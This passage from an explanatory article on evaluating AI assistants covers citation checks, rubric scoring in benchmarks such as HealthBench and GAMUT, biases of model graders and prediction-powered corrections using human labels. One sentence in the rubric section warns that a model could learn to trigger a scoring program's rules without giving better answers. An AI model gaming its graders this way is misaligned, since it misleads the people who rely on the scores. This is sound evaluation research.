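|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days", citing the help page | Yes | Yes | No |
| "You have 30 days", citing the delivery page | Yes | No | No |
| "Delivery takes three days", citing the help page | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You have 45 days", citing the help page | No | No | Yes |

The reply in the first row would pass every check of support and citation but still give the customer the wrong deadline. FACTS Grounding would fail the reply in the last row because it requires models to follow the document even where it conflicts with information from their training. That is a fair test of whether a model follows instructions, but the shop can't treat the score as the share of customers who got correct information.

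An answer can match its sources and still mislead if those sources are one-sided. If a manufacturer's brochure quotes only satisfied customers, "Customers find these boots comfortable" is supported and accurately cited, even if a third of buyers return them because they pinch. DeepTRACE measures one-sided answers separately because citation checks can't detect them. It found that 83% of Perplexity search's answers to debate questions gave arguments for only one side, but it doesn't test whether the answers were right.

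A recording used as the source can also contain an interpreter's mistakes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, interpreters in simulated consultations made 20 errors, such as leaving out a patient's remark about poor hearing. One AI scribe carried 11 of these errors into the medical note, and another carried 12. A checker that compared the note with the interpreter's English would miss them. An automatic transcript used as the source may be wrong too. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* cites earlier studies with transcription error rates between 8.9% and 48%.

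Models also often give a correct answer with a bad citation. For *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), medical experts reviewed 8,036 questions about hospital discharge summaries, each followed by a question about which sections supported the answer. The 24 language models tested were worse at identifying the sections than at answering. Some of the wrong options contained all the right sections plus unnecessary ones, so a model could lose marks only for citing too much.

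Even with a better support checker, establishing whether a claim is true requires someone to decide which sources are reliable and on what date the claim has to be true. Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from a list of 1,397 web domains, mostly those of public bodies, companies and news organisations. They also attached a date to each label, because the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time. Three annotators then checked every claim, at about $7.50 each claim. At that price, checking the eight claims in the reply about the boots would cost $60, and checking 400 such replies would cost $24,000. The shop could check its replies for far less, because its current policy and order records settle most refund questions, but someone would have to make sure the checker has the current policy.

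## Scoring against expert-written criteria

Checking a reply against the shop's policy can reveal an invented fee, but not whether inventing a fee is worse than leaving out the deadline. Someone has to decide what a good reply contains and how much each part counts. A rubric records those decisions as a list of criteria, usually with points.

### From one judgement to four

Suppose a customer asks how to return a jacket, and the shop scores two replies against four criteria.

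| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the 30-day time limit | +5 | Yes | No |
| Says the customer needs the receipt | +3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to start a return | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Invents a fee | −4 | Yes | No |
| Total out of 10 | | 3 | 5 |

The reviewer answers four narrow questions instead of deciding whether the whole reply is good. If *pᵢ* is the number of points for criterion *i*, and *mᵢ* is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, then

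score = Σ *pᵢmᵢ* / (sum of the positive points)

Reply A earns 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points out of 10. If two reviewers gave it different scores, the shop could see which criterion they disagreed on.

Which reply ranks higher depends on the points given to each criterion. With a penalty of 1 instead of 4, reply A would score 6 and beat reply B. Reply A scores higher whenever the penalty is below 2, which is the difference between the points for the time limit and those for the receipt. The shop could look for evidence to help set the penalty, such as how many customers give up on a return after reading about a fee. It would still have to decide how much a lost customer matters compared with one who turns up without a receipt.

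Adding up points also assumes that the good parts of a reply can make up for the bad ones. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) object that a flat list of weighted criteria can't easily express prerequisites, alternatives or overrides. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, for example, the scoring should change so that a reply loses points for recommending amoxicillin without a warning. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of them. The shop could likewise give a zero to any reply with an invented fee.

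### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, applies the points method to medical advice. The model under test writes the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, software generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to expose models' weaknesses. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty, so a HealthBench score doesn't estimate how well a model answers ordinary health questions.

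The 48,562 criteria came from 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the UK government's published version of the test, 39% of the criteria cover completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused 3,474 of the rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews. Those rubrics had 2 to 48 criteria each, with a median of 12, and 30% of the criteria described something a reply should avoid.

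Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why people need insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 for fabricating clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A reply that met the other three positive criteria but ignored her fear and fabricated clinical information would get 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 points out of 22, or 36%. One reply's score can be negative, but HealthBench limits the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1.

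A model grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. To test it, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against these verdicts. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, and a grader that always gave that answer would score about 0.44. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and the physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement among the physicians.

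That is a modest standard, because the physicians often disagreed with each other. Usually two of them judged each case (one reply on one criterion), and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases, a kappa of just under 0.4. The test also covers only the 34 shared criteria, whereas 85% of the criteria in the AI Overviews study were specific to one conversation. Conversation-specific criteria may be easier for GPT-4.1 to apply, since a criterion about one patient's dose leaves less to interpret than "seeks context when needed", but the published agreement figures don't show whether they are.

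Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of the physicians' disagreement. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case and includes both considered differences of opinion and careless slips. Removing the seven physicians with the most unusual votes hardly changed the disagreement rate. The odds of a split more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test writers could therefore prevent some disagreement by supplying the missing facts, though missing context and ambiguous wording account for only about 3% of the variation.

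HealthBench scores also change with the grader. Inspect Evals used the smaller GPT-4o mini as the grader and gave the model o3 a score of 50%, compared with 60% in OpenAI's paper. On a subset of hard questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% instead of 2%. Each rerun covered only 250 questions, but the standard errors were about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. HealthBench scores can therefore be compared only if the same grader produced them.

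OpenAI released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, in April 2026. It uses conversations that physicians wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians, covering patient care advice, medical writing and research. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians, reports that OpenAI kept 525 of 15,079 candidate tasks and that at least three physicians adjudicated each one. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the scoring adjusts for length because automatic graders can give longer replies higher scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had web access and unlimited time.

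### GAMUT

Suppose forty local shops accept parcels, and a customer asks where to take one. A good reply names any two or three of them. A flat rubric with one criterion per shop would mark that reply as almost entirely incomplete.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi et al., 2026) presents Meta's GAMUT benchmark, which was designed to handle such cases. Rubric writers first describe a complete answer using five types of item. Fixed rules then turn each item into checks that a model grader can apply one at a time. The table applies those rules to the refund desk.

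| Type of item | Example | Resulting checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | The time limit is 30 days | One check |
| Strict list | The parcel must contain the jacket and the receipt | One check per item |
| Flexible list | Six shops accept parcels | "Names at least two of these six", plus one less important check per shop |
| Process | Request a label, pack the jacket, hand in the parcel | One check per step, plus one for the order |
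| Relationship | How an exchange differs from a refund | One check for mentioning exchanges, plus one per difference |

If a flexible list has more than seven options, like the forty shops, the rules replace the separate checks with a few higher thresholds, such as naming at least five. This keeps minor details from dominating the rubric.

Each item also belongs to one of three tiers of importance. Content that a correct answer must contain makes up 60% of the score, content that clearly improves the answer 30%, and background 10%. Within a tier, the grader sorts the checks into four groups. If *M* checks are met, *P* partly met, *S* missing and *C* contradicted by the answer, the tier's score is

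(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

Errors lower the score more than omissions do. An answer that meets four checks, partly meets a fifth and omits a sixth scores 4.5/6, or 75%. If it gets the sixth wrong instead, it scores 2.5/7, or 36%.

GAMUT has 1,813 questions about photographs, such as what a dish is and how people prepare it. Most of the photographs were taken with smart glasses. The average rubric has about 15 checks. Of the questions, 98% needed something other than simple facts, and 86% needed a flexible list. The benchmark's designers asked for open-ended questions that take several steps of research, so these proportions would probably be lower for ordinary requests. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. It left out the content of 29% of the checks and contradicted only 4%.

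Two strong graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked all 14 tested models in the same order, and their scores for each model differed by at most 1.8 points. Neither favoured its own answers. A weaker grader, Qwen3-VL 235B, gave scores about 4 to 11 points higher and swapped the order of a few models with similar scores.

All three graders used the same rubrics, though, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bias in the rubrics. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the first drafts of the rubrics, and Gemini models took first and second place. A small in-house team revised the drafts and checked them against web sources, which should have removed most false facts. But there are many true facts about any dish, and the drafts may have favoured the ones Gemini tends to mention. Comparing the results with those from rubrics drafted by another model would test this.

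### When models write the rubrics

Writing a rubric for each question takes a lot of expert labor. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, mentions HealthBench, which involved 262 physicians, and another benchmark that needed over 10 hours of experts' time. Several studies in 2026 therefore tested whether a language model could write the criteria, but they measured success against different standards.

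*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) used physicians' rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions as the standard. Three models each wrote a rubric for every question without seeing the physicians' version. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, answered the questions, then edited each answer as little as possible to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric. If the two rubrics measure the same thing, the edited answer should also meet more of the physicians' criteria than the original.

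Editing answers to meet model-written criteria mostly didn't help them meet the physicians' criteria. When Opus 5 wrote the rubrics, the edited answers met a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had failed. When Qwen3.8-27B or DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote them, there was no statistically significant gain. But when GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to fail every model-written criterion, they also failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that they had previously met.

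Skalnes and colleagues conclude that model-written rubrics are more useful for detecting a decline than as a target for improvement. Such a rubric might show the shop that a new version of its assistant was much worse, but it might miss a slight decline, because the edited answers in the experiment failed everything at once. If the shop trained its assistant to score well on the rubric, customers might notice no improvement.

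The experiment doesn't establish that the physicians' criteria are better. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to meet all of the physicians' criteria, the answers' scores on the model-written rubrics also rose little. The two sets of criteria seem to overlap on the basics of a good answer but differ on what else it should include. The models' additions may sometimes be just as useful to a patient.

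*From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) used people's preferences between two answers as a more independent standard. The test used 230 questions from RubricBench, a collection of questions with human-written criteria.

| Criteria given to the model grader | Agreement with people's preferences |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Written by a model from the question alone | 47% |
| Written by a model with the researchers' method | 53% |
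| Written by people | 75% |

The method has the model borrow relevant criteria from earlier human-written rubrics, even ones on other topics. For example, a rule that a restaurant bill must include the service charge can suggest that a hotel price must include taxes. With a newer model, rubrics written from the question alone reached 55%, and the method added only one point. Better models may therefore narrow the gap with human-written criteria, which were still about 20 points ahead.

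*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how model-written and expert rubrics ranked eight models' answers to 700 questions. Rankings from the best model-written rubrics had an average correlation of 0.46 with the expert rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. For the three answers that the expert rubric scored highest on each question, the best correlation was only 0.21. Some drop is expected because close scores are harder to put in order, but the drop also fits the results of Skalnes and colleagues, in which model-written rubrics could recognise a bad answer but were little help in improving a good one.

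In both *GenRubric* and the HealthBench experiment, a rubric scored well if it matched the experts' rubric, so a model would get no credit for including a valuable criterion the experts had missed. Deng and colleagues found signs that this matters. One method they tested matched the human-written criteria less closely than the simplest method did, but its rubrics agreed with people's preferences more often.

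Letting one model both write the criteria and apply them is also risky. According to the survey, doing so inflated scores in ProfBench, a benchmark of professional work, in a way that human-written rubrics did not.

### What remains a judgement

Rubrics make scoring more repeatable, which is the procedural kind of objectivity that Douglas described. Dhole and colleagues had language models turn criteria into computer programs, which always give the same answer the same score and have rules that anyone can read. On a test of argument quality, the best program picked the better of two texts 91% of the time, compared with 76% for a model grader using the written criteria. On HealthBench the figures were 53% and 52%, little better than guessing, although that test used a few general criteria instead of the physicians' specific ones. The researchers warn that a model could learn to trigger a program's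 rules without giving a better answer.

The criteria and points still depend on somebody's judgement. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because physicians set the points without a transparent reason for ranking one element above another. It instead generates criteria automatically from official medical guidelines, which gives each criterion a source that others can check. The shop could do something similar by linking each criterion to a line in its policy. But a guideline is itself a committee's judgement, and it may not cover how to talk to somebody who is afraid of needles.

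The choice of points may matter less for a whole benchmark than for two replies about a jacket. *DRACO* (2026), a test of research agents by the search company Perplexity, has 100 tasks with about 39 criteria each. The points range from +20 to −500, with −500 for dangerous medical recommendations. When the researchers ignored the points and calculated the percentage of criteria passed, the seven systems came out in the same order, with Perplexity's own in the first two places. The shop could run the same check by scoring its replies with several plausible sets of points. If one version of the assistant wins under all of them, the exact points don't affect which version to choose. The check doesn't test the choice of criteria, because every calculation uses the same list.

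### Criteria that change during review

People often discover what they want only when they see an output that lacks it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), and found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out their criteria. At the shop, a reviewer might read thirty replies before finding one that promises a nonexistent discount, and only then realise that the criterion about invented fees should cover any invented term.

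Later benchmarks have built such revision into their procedures. For *DRACO*, one expert drafted each rubric and a second reviewed it. The team then used the rubric to score Perplexity's research agent. If the agent scored above 90%, the team treated the task as too easy or the rubric as too lenient and sent the task back to the first expert. This happened to about 45% of the tasks. The final rubrics therefore reflect both what the experts wanted from a report and what one system could already do.

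Revision can improve a rubric, but it makes earlier scores out of date. If the shop widens its criterion after thirty replies, it has to rescore those thirty, or the replies that reviewers happened to read later will look worse. It also shouldn't report results only for the replies that shaped the rubric. It is safer to revise the criteria on one batch, freeze them, and score a fresh batch. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise medical evidence, takes a similar precaution in its planned validation by physicians, fixing the sample and the analysis before anyone assigns a grade. Freezing a rubric preserves its mistakes, so the shop would need to reopen it from time to time.

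### Good answers that earn nothing

A rubric gives no points for useful information that its writers didn't think to list. A reply might tell the customer that she can exchange her jacket for a larger size in any store that afternoon. She may find this more useful than anything else in the reply, but it earns nothing if it isn't in the rubric. GAMUT's flexible lists reduce this problem but don't remove it. If a rubric lists seven dishes and the answer names a valid eighth, the eighth "neither helps nor hurts".

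HealthBench may contain many such cases. Inspect Evals lists an average score of 13% for replies that physicians wrote without AI. Physicians who could consult the models of April 2025 scored 48%, about the same as those models on their own. Skalnes and colleagues also compared physicians' replies with deliberately bad ones, which a model had written to satisfy the criteria for an unrelated question. Under the physicians' rubrics, the physicians' replies scored higher only about 60% of the time. In a similar test by Deng and colleagues, the figure was 56%.

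Skalnes and colleagues take their result as a reason to doubt that physicians' replies are a gold standard. That is plausible, since doctors don't normally write long chat messages, and a short reply can leave out things a patient needs. But the rubrics may also be at fault. Because 39% of the criteria concern completeness, a brief reply with the right advice could score badly, and good judgement about what to leave out would earn no points. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but it would help to have other physicians compare the replies without seeing the rubric.

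The shop could use the same remedy on a small scale. Reviewers could note anything valuable or harmful in a reply that no criterion covers, and the shop could add whatever comes up repeatedly to the next version of the rubric. It could also have people compare some pairs of replies without the rubric. If they often preferred the lower-scoring reply, the rubric might have a missing criterion or badly chosen point values.

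## Correcting automatic grades with a small human sample

The shop's reviewers can apply a rubric to a few hundred replies a week, while a model grader can apply it to all 10,000 replies a day. But the grader makes mistakes, and its verdicts alone don't show how many. The shop can have people label a small random sample of the replies the grader labels, then use the differences to correct the grader's average.

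### How a model grader works

For each reply, a program fills a prompt template with the customer's question, the assistant's reply, the refund policy and the rubric. It asks the grader for "pass" or "fail" in a fixed format and stores the answer. Some teams instead show the grader two outputs and ask which is better. With either method, features of the text unrelated to quality can affect the verdict.

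The order in which a grader sees two outputs can affect its verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four graders each judged 1,200 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. When the graders had to pick a winner, GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times, and therefore a different output each time, on 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%. Choosing at random would give 50%, though some of these pairs may have been nearly equal in quality.

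*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first output's share of wins is from one half. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. A gap near zero doesn't prove a grader is consistent, because the grader could favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others. A common remedy is to run both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. The shop's grader grades one reply at a time, so it avoids this problem.

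Length is harder to rule out as a cause, because a longer answer may be better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of graders, avoids this problem by looking at pairs that people had rated as ties. When a grader picked a winner in these pairs, it chose the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Compared with people, GPT-4o mini clearly favoured longer responses, while two small models slightly favoured shorter ones.

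Graders may also favour their own outputs, or outputs in their own style. However, a model that ranks its own answers first might simply have written the best ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, therefore compares the ranks that different graders give the same response. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that got a hard question wrong will probably also miss the mistake when it grades its own answer, which would look like favouritism. It therefore checks whether the grader prefers its own wrong answer more than it prefers a similarly wrong answer from an equally capable model.

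*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether graders favour their own outputs because the wording is familiar, by comparing only outputs that the grader finds about equally predictable. Among the most predictable outputs, the self-preference ratio (1 means no preference) was still 1.48 on a programming benchmark but only 1.03 on HealthBench. On the programming benchmark, it rose to 1.88 for outputs that the grader recognised as its own. Removing the model's name from an output may therefore not prevent self-preference.

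### Why more automatic labels don't remove bias

Suppose 77% of the shop's replies are good, and the grader passes 85%. The margin of error is 0.7 percentage points with 10,000 automatic labels and 0.07 with a million. But both margins are centered on the grader's pass rate, which is 8 points too high.

If *b* is the grader's bias, *p* its pass rate and *N* the number of labels, the expected squared error is

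*b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*

Only the second term shrinks as *N* grows. The typical error (the square root of this sum) is 8.8 points with 100 labels and 8.0 with 10,000. With 10,000 labels, the interval is so narrow that it almost certainly excludes the true value.

Gao and colleagues used GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, to estimate the difference in quality between pairs of translation systems. The resulting 95% intervals contained the difference measured by human ratings only about 30% of the time.

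### The basic correction

Let *F* be the grader's label for a reply and *Y* the human label, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Over any set of replies,

average of *Y* = average of *F* + average of (*Y* − *F*)

This holds however bad the grader is. The first term on the right needs no human labels, so the shop can estimate it from a huge number of replies. The second needs both kinds of label, and the shop can estimate it from a small random sample. If the grader alone labels *N* replies, and both the grader and a person label another *n*, the estimate is

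(1/*N*) Σ *Fᵢ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*Yⱼ* − *Fⱼ*)

This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The "predictions" are the automatic labels, which predict how a person would label each output.

Suppose the grader passes 85% of 10,000 replies, and the shop has a separate random sample of 200 labelled both ways.

| | Human passes | Human fails |
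|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 152 | 20 |
| **Grader fails** | 4 | 24 |

The grader passed 20 replies that the human failed, and it failed 4 that the human passed. The average of *Y* − *F* is therefore (4 − 20)/200, or −8 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 85% − 8% = 77%.

The two samples are separate, so their variances add. *Y* − *F* is 1 or −1 for 24 of the 200 replies and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 24/200 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The standard error is

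√(0.85 × 0.15/10,000 + 0.1136/200) ≈ 0.024

and the margin of error is about 4.7 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 78%, plus or minus 5.7. The grader alone gives 85%, plus or minus 0.7, which is precise and wrong.

The correction narrows the margin because human and automatic labels usually agree. With human labels alone, the margin depends on all the variation between good and bad replies, but after the correction it depends mostly on the disagreements. About 98% of the remaining variance comes from the 200 replies with both kinds of label, so ten times as many automatic labels would still leave the margin at 4.7 points.

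With a poor automatic grader, the basic correction can give a less precise estimate than the human grades alone. If the grader and the human graders had disagreed on 60 of the 200 replies, 30 in each direction, the margin of error would have been 7.6 points.

### How much weight to give the grader

A later version, often called PPI++, avoids this problem by adding a tuning weight, λ:

average human label on the *n* replies + λ × (average automatic label on the *N* replies − average automatic label on the *n* replies)

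In the example, the calculation starts from the human figure of 78%. The grader passed 86% of the shared sample but only 85% of the 10,000, which suggests that the replies in the shared sample were slightly better than usual, so the shop should lower its 78% a little. With λ at 1, it subtracts the full percentage point and gets the basic correction, and with λ at 0, it ignores the grader and keeps 78%.

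The weight that gives the narrowest margin is

λ = Cov(*Y*, *F*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*F*)]

The covariance measures how much the two labels vary together. For the 200 replies it is 0.76 − 0.78 × 0.86 = 0.0892, and the variance of the grader's labels is 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.1204. These give a weight of about 0.73, an estimate of 77.3% and a margin of about 4.5 points.

If the grader's labels are unrelated to the human ones, the best weight is zero, and the shop does no worse than if it had used the human labels alone. Even a grader whose labels tend to be the opposite of the human ones can help, because the weight becomes negative. But this guarantee applies to large samples, since the shop must estimate the weight from the same few human labels. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 20 human labels, a standard test of this kind found a nonexistent difference between two systems up to 12.3%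 of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random to see what chance alone would produce, stayed close to 5%.

Using a single weight also assumes that the grader is about equally useful everywhere. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a model's predictions rise with the true values in one half of the data and fall in the other. The covariance over all the data is zero, so the best single weight is zero, even though the predictions are informative within each half. Using only the predictions from one half reduces the variance by up to about 16%, and the estimate stays unbiased if the same filter applies to both samples. The shop might find that its grader is reliable on ordinary refunds but useless on final-sale goods.

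### Correcting by the grader's error rates

An older method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, estimates how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, then corrects its failure rate with the formula given earlier for imperfect reviewers, (*r* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*). The grader caught 24 of the 44 replies that people failed (*c* = 54.5%) and wrongly failed 4 of the 156 that people passed (*f* = 2.6%). It fails 15% of all replies (*r* = 15%), so the corrected failure rate is 23.9%, and 76.1% of replies are good.

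| Method | Estimated share of good replies | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 85% | 0.7 points |
| Human labels alone | 78% | 5.7 points |
| Basic correction | 77% | 4.7 points |
| Correction with tuning weight | 77.3% | 4.5 points |
| Correction by error rates | 76.1% | 7.6 points |

The error-rate method does worse here than human labels alone because the share of bad replies that the grader catches is estimated from only 44 cases, and dividing by *c* − *f*, about 0.52, nearly doubles any error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the basic prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the error-rate method in large samples. It also shows that, for pass-or-fail labels, the prediction-powered estimate with the best tuning weight reaches the lowest variance possible in large samples without further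 assumptions. On scales with more levels, other methods can have lower variance.

If the assistant changes, correcting with the grader's error rates has an advantage over reusing a fixed correction. Suppose a new version gives good replies 60% of the time and the grader's error rates stay the same. The grader would pass about 77% of the replies. If the shop reused last month's correction of −8 points, it would report 69%, but the error-rate formula would give the correct 60%. However, a new version may make new kinds of mistakes, which the grader may be better or worse at catching, so a fresh human sample is safer.

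Error rates can also help a team decide whether a system is good enough to release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the failure rate that the grader reports. If the shop will tolerate 25% bad replies, a grader with these error rates should fail fewer than 15.6%. The paper lowers this limit to allow for uncertainty, so that the chance of approving an unacceptable assistant stays at about 5%. With 200 human labels, the limit falls to 12.1%. The grader failed 15% of replies, so the shop can't approve its assistant.

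If the shop knew the error rates exactly, the limit would be 15.0%, so most of the reduction comes from having to estimate them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that prediction-powered methods are better at recognising an acceptable system. They accept this disadvantage because the error rates show what is wrong with a grader. One that misses 45% of bad replies, for example, needs to get better at detecting them.

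With very few human labels, estimates of a grader's error rates can be implausible. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and both error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This adds some bias but reduces random variation. In their tests, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

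### When high agreement leads to a false finding

Many researchers check an automatic grader against a few human labels, report high agreement and then analyse the grader's labels as if people had given them. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tests how often this leads to false findings and introduces evalstats, a free software package that applies prediction-powered corrections to nine common statistical tests.

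Arawjo simulated data in which the groups did not differ, such as two assistants of equal quality, and varied the graders' bias and random error. A properly working test should falsely find a difference in about 5% of such cases. Across 2,046 scenarios per test, each repeated 200 times, the rate for the corrected tests stayed close to 5%, while the rate for tests on the raw automatic labels was often far higher.

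For graded scores, the risk of false positives was often highest when agreement was high. On five-point scales, the false-positive rate peaked when common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect", and returned to normal only above 0.99. For pass-or-fail labels, a higher kappa meant a lower risk, but a kappa of 0.81 could still come with a false-positive rate of about 37%.

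For example, suppose two assistants are equally good, and a grader matches the human scores exactly except that it adds 0.4 points to every reply from the wordier one. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the grader's scores correlate with them at 0.98. With 200 replies from each assistant, though, the false difference of 0.4 is four standard errors from zero, which is highly statistically significant. A much more erratic grader with the same bias would have a lower correlation, but its random errors would often keep the false difference from reaching significance.

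Arawjo also demonstrates a false finding with real data, 860 essays on four topics by students in the United States who were learning English. Trained raters gave every topic almost the same average score, between 3.06 and 3.15 out of 5. Six language models also scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, kappa between the models and the human raters was 0.66, which researchers often call "substantial" agreement.

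The automatic scores differed significantly between essay topics (*p* = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics appeared to differ. The human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). The models had scored essays about being busy about 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning slightly too low. After the automatic scores were corrected with the human sample, *p* was 0.31 and no pair appeared to differ.

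Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random samples of human labels, and the false finding remained in only 3.7% of them. Using the 30 human labels per topic without the grader would also have given a false finding 3.7% of the time. The correction makes the grader safe to use, and the grader then makes real differences easier to detect. Arawjo chose these four topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that a careful study can produce a false finding this way, but not how often published studies do.

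Bias can also hide a real improvement. In an example with invented data, Arawjo supposes that a developer rewrites a system prompt to make an assistant's feedback plainer. The change improves the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens it. Because the grader rewards length, the raw scores show no gain. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Agreement between the human labels and the grader was 0.83, so a developer who checked only agreement would have missed the bias.

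The software doesn't yet guard against overly narrow intervals when a small sample shows perfect agreement. If the shop's reviewers and the grader agreed on all 30 replies they both graded, the correction would be zero and the interval would be as narrow as one based on the grader alone. But by the rule of three, 30 agreements are compatible with disagreement on up to 10% of replies. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items for each condition, one that the grader wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, and disclosing this in the report.

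### How many human labels a grader saves

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. If *n* of *M* outputs in total have human labels, the correction makes them worth about

*n* / [1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*M*)]

human labels without a grader. In the shop's example, ρ² is about 0.39, so its 200 labels do the work of about 320. Even unlimited automatic labels would raise that only to about 325. To halve the margin of error, the shop would need the equivalent of four times as many human labels, and therefore a grader with ρ² of at least 0.75.

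Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends using a grader only if ρ² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, the same as the shop's grader. In the simulations, human labels were worth about 1.5 times as much at a ρ² of 0.4 and about 2.3 times as much at a ρ² of 0.6. If ρ² is below 0.2, a team may gain almost nothing from the grader and would do better to improve it or use the human labels alone.

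The software reports no corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30. A small human sample also limits the absolute gain from automatic grading. With 30 human labels, 300 automatic ones and ρ² of 0.4, the grader adds the equivalent of only 17 human labels. Whether that justifies building and checking a grader depends on how expensive human labels are.

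Gao and colleagues studied how many human labels automatic metrics can save in machine translation, using six sets of human ratings from WMT and 25 to 35 metrics for each. They compared systems in pairs, so the relevant correlation was between the difference in the two systems' metric scores and the difference in their human ratings on the same passages. The square of this correlation is approximately the share of human labels that the metric saves. If the square is 0.4, a team can reach the same precision with 40% fewer human labels.

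Most metrics would save much less. Across all the metrics and pairs of systems, the correlation between differences averaged 0.17 to 0.25, depending on the dataset, and a correlation of 0.25 saves only about 6%. These averages include weak metrics. MetricX, a strong one, narrowed the intervals considerably more than BLEU, which still helped a little.

The metrics tracked the quality of one system's translations better than differences between two systems, with average correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. The shop's grader might likewise help more in estimating one assistant's pass rate than in comparing two versions. The shop should still test both versions on the same questions. In Gao and colleagues' data, using different passages for each system increased the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average.

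### Choosing what people label as results arrive

A team may also need fewer human labels if it uses the results so far to choose what to label next. If two of ten models are clearly ahead, comparing those two again is more informative than comparing the weakest pair. On Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, even many votes can leave the order unclear. In October 2026, the true rank of its top-ranked model for mathematics could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th.

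*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines this adaptive labelling with automatic grades. It simulates a contest between ten models, with 10,000 human votes per trial and automatic grades on another 30,000 prompts.

| Method | Trials that correctly identified the best model with confidence |
|---|---|
| Random pairs, votes only | 38% |
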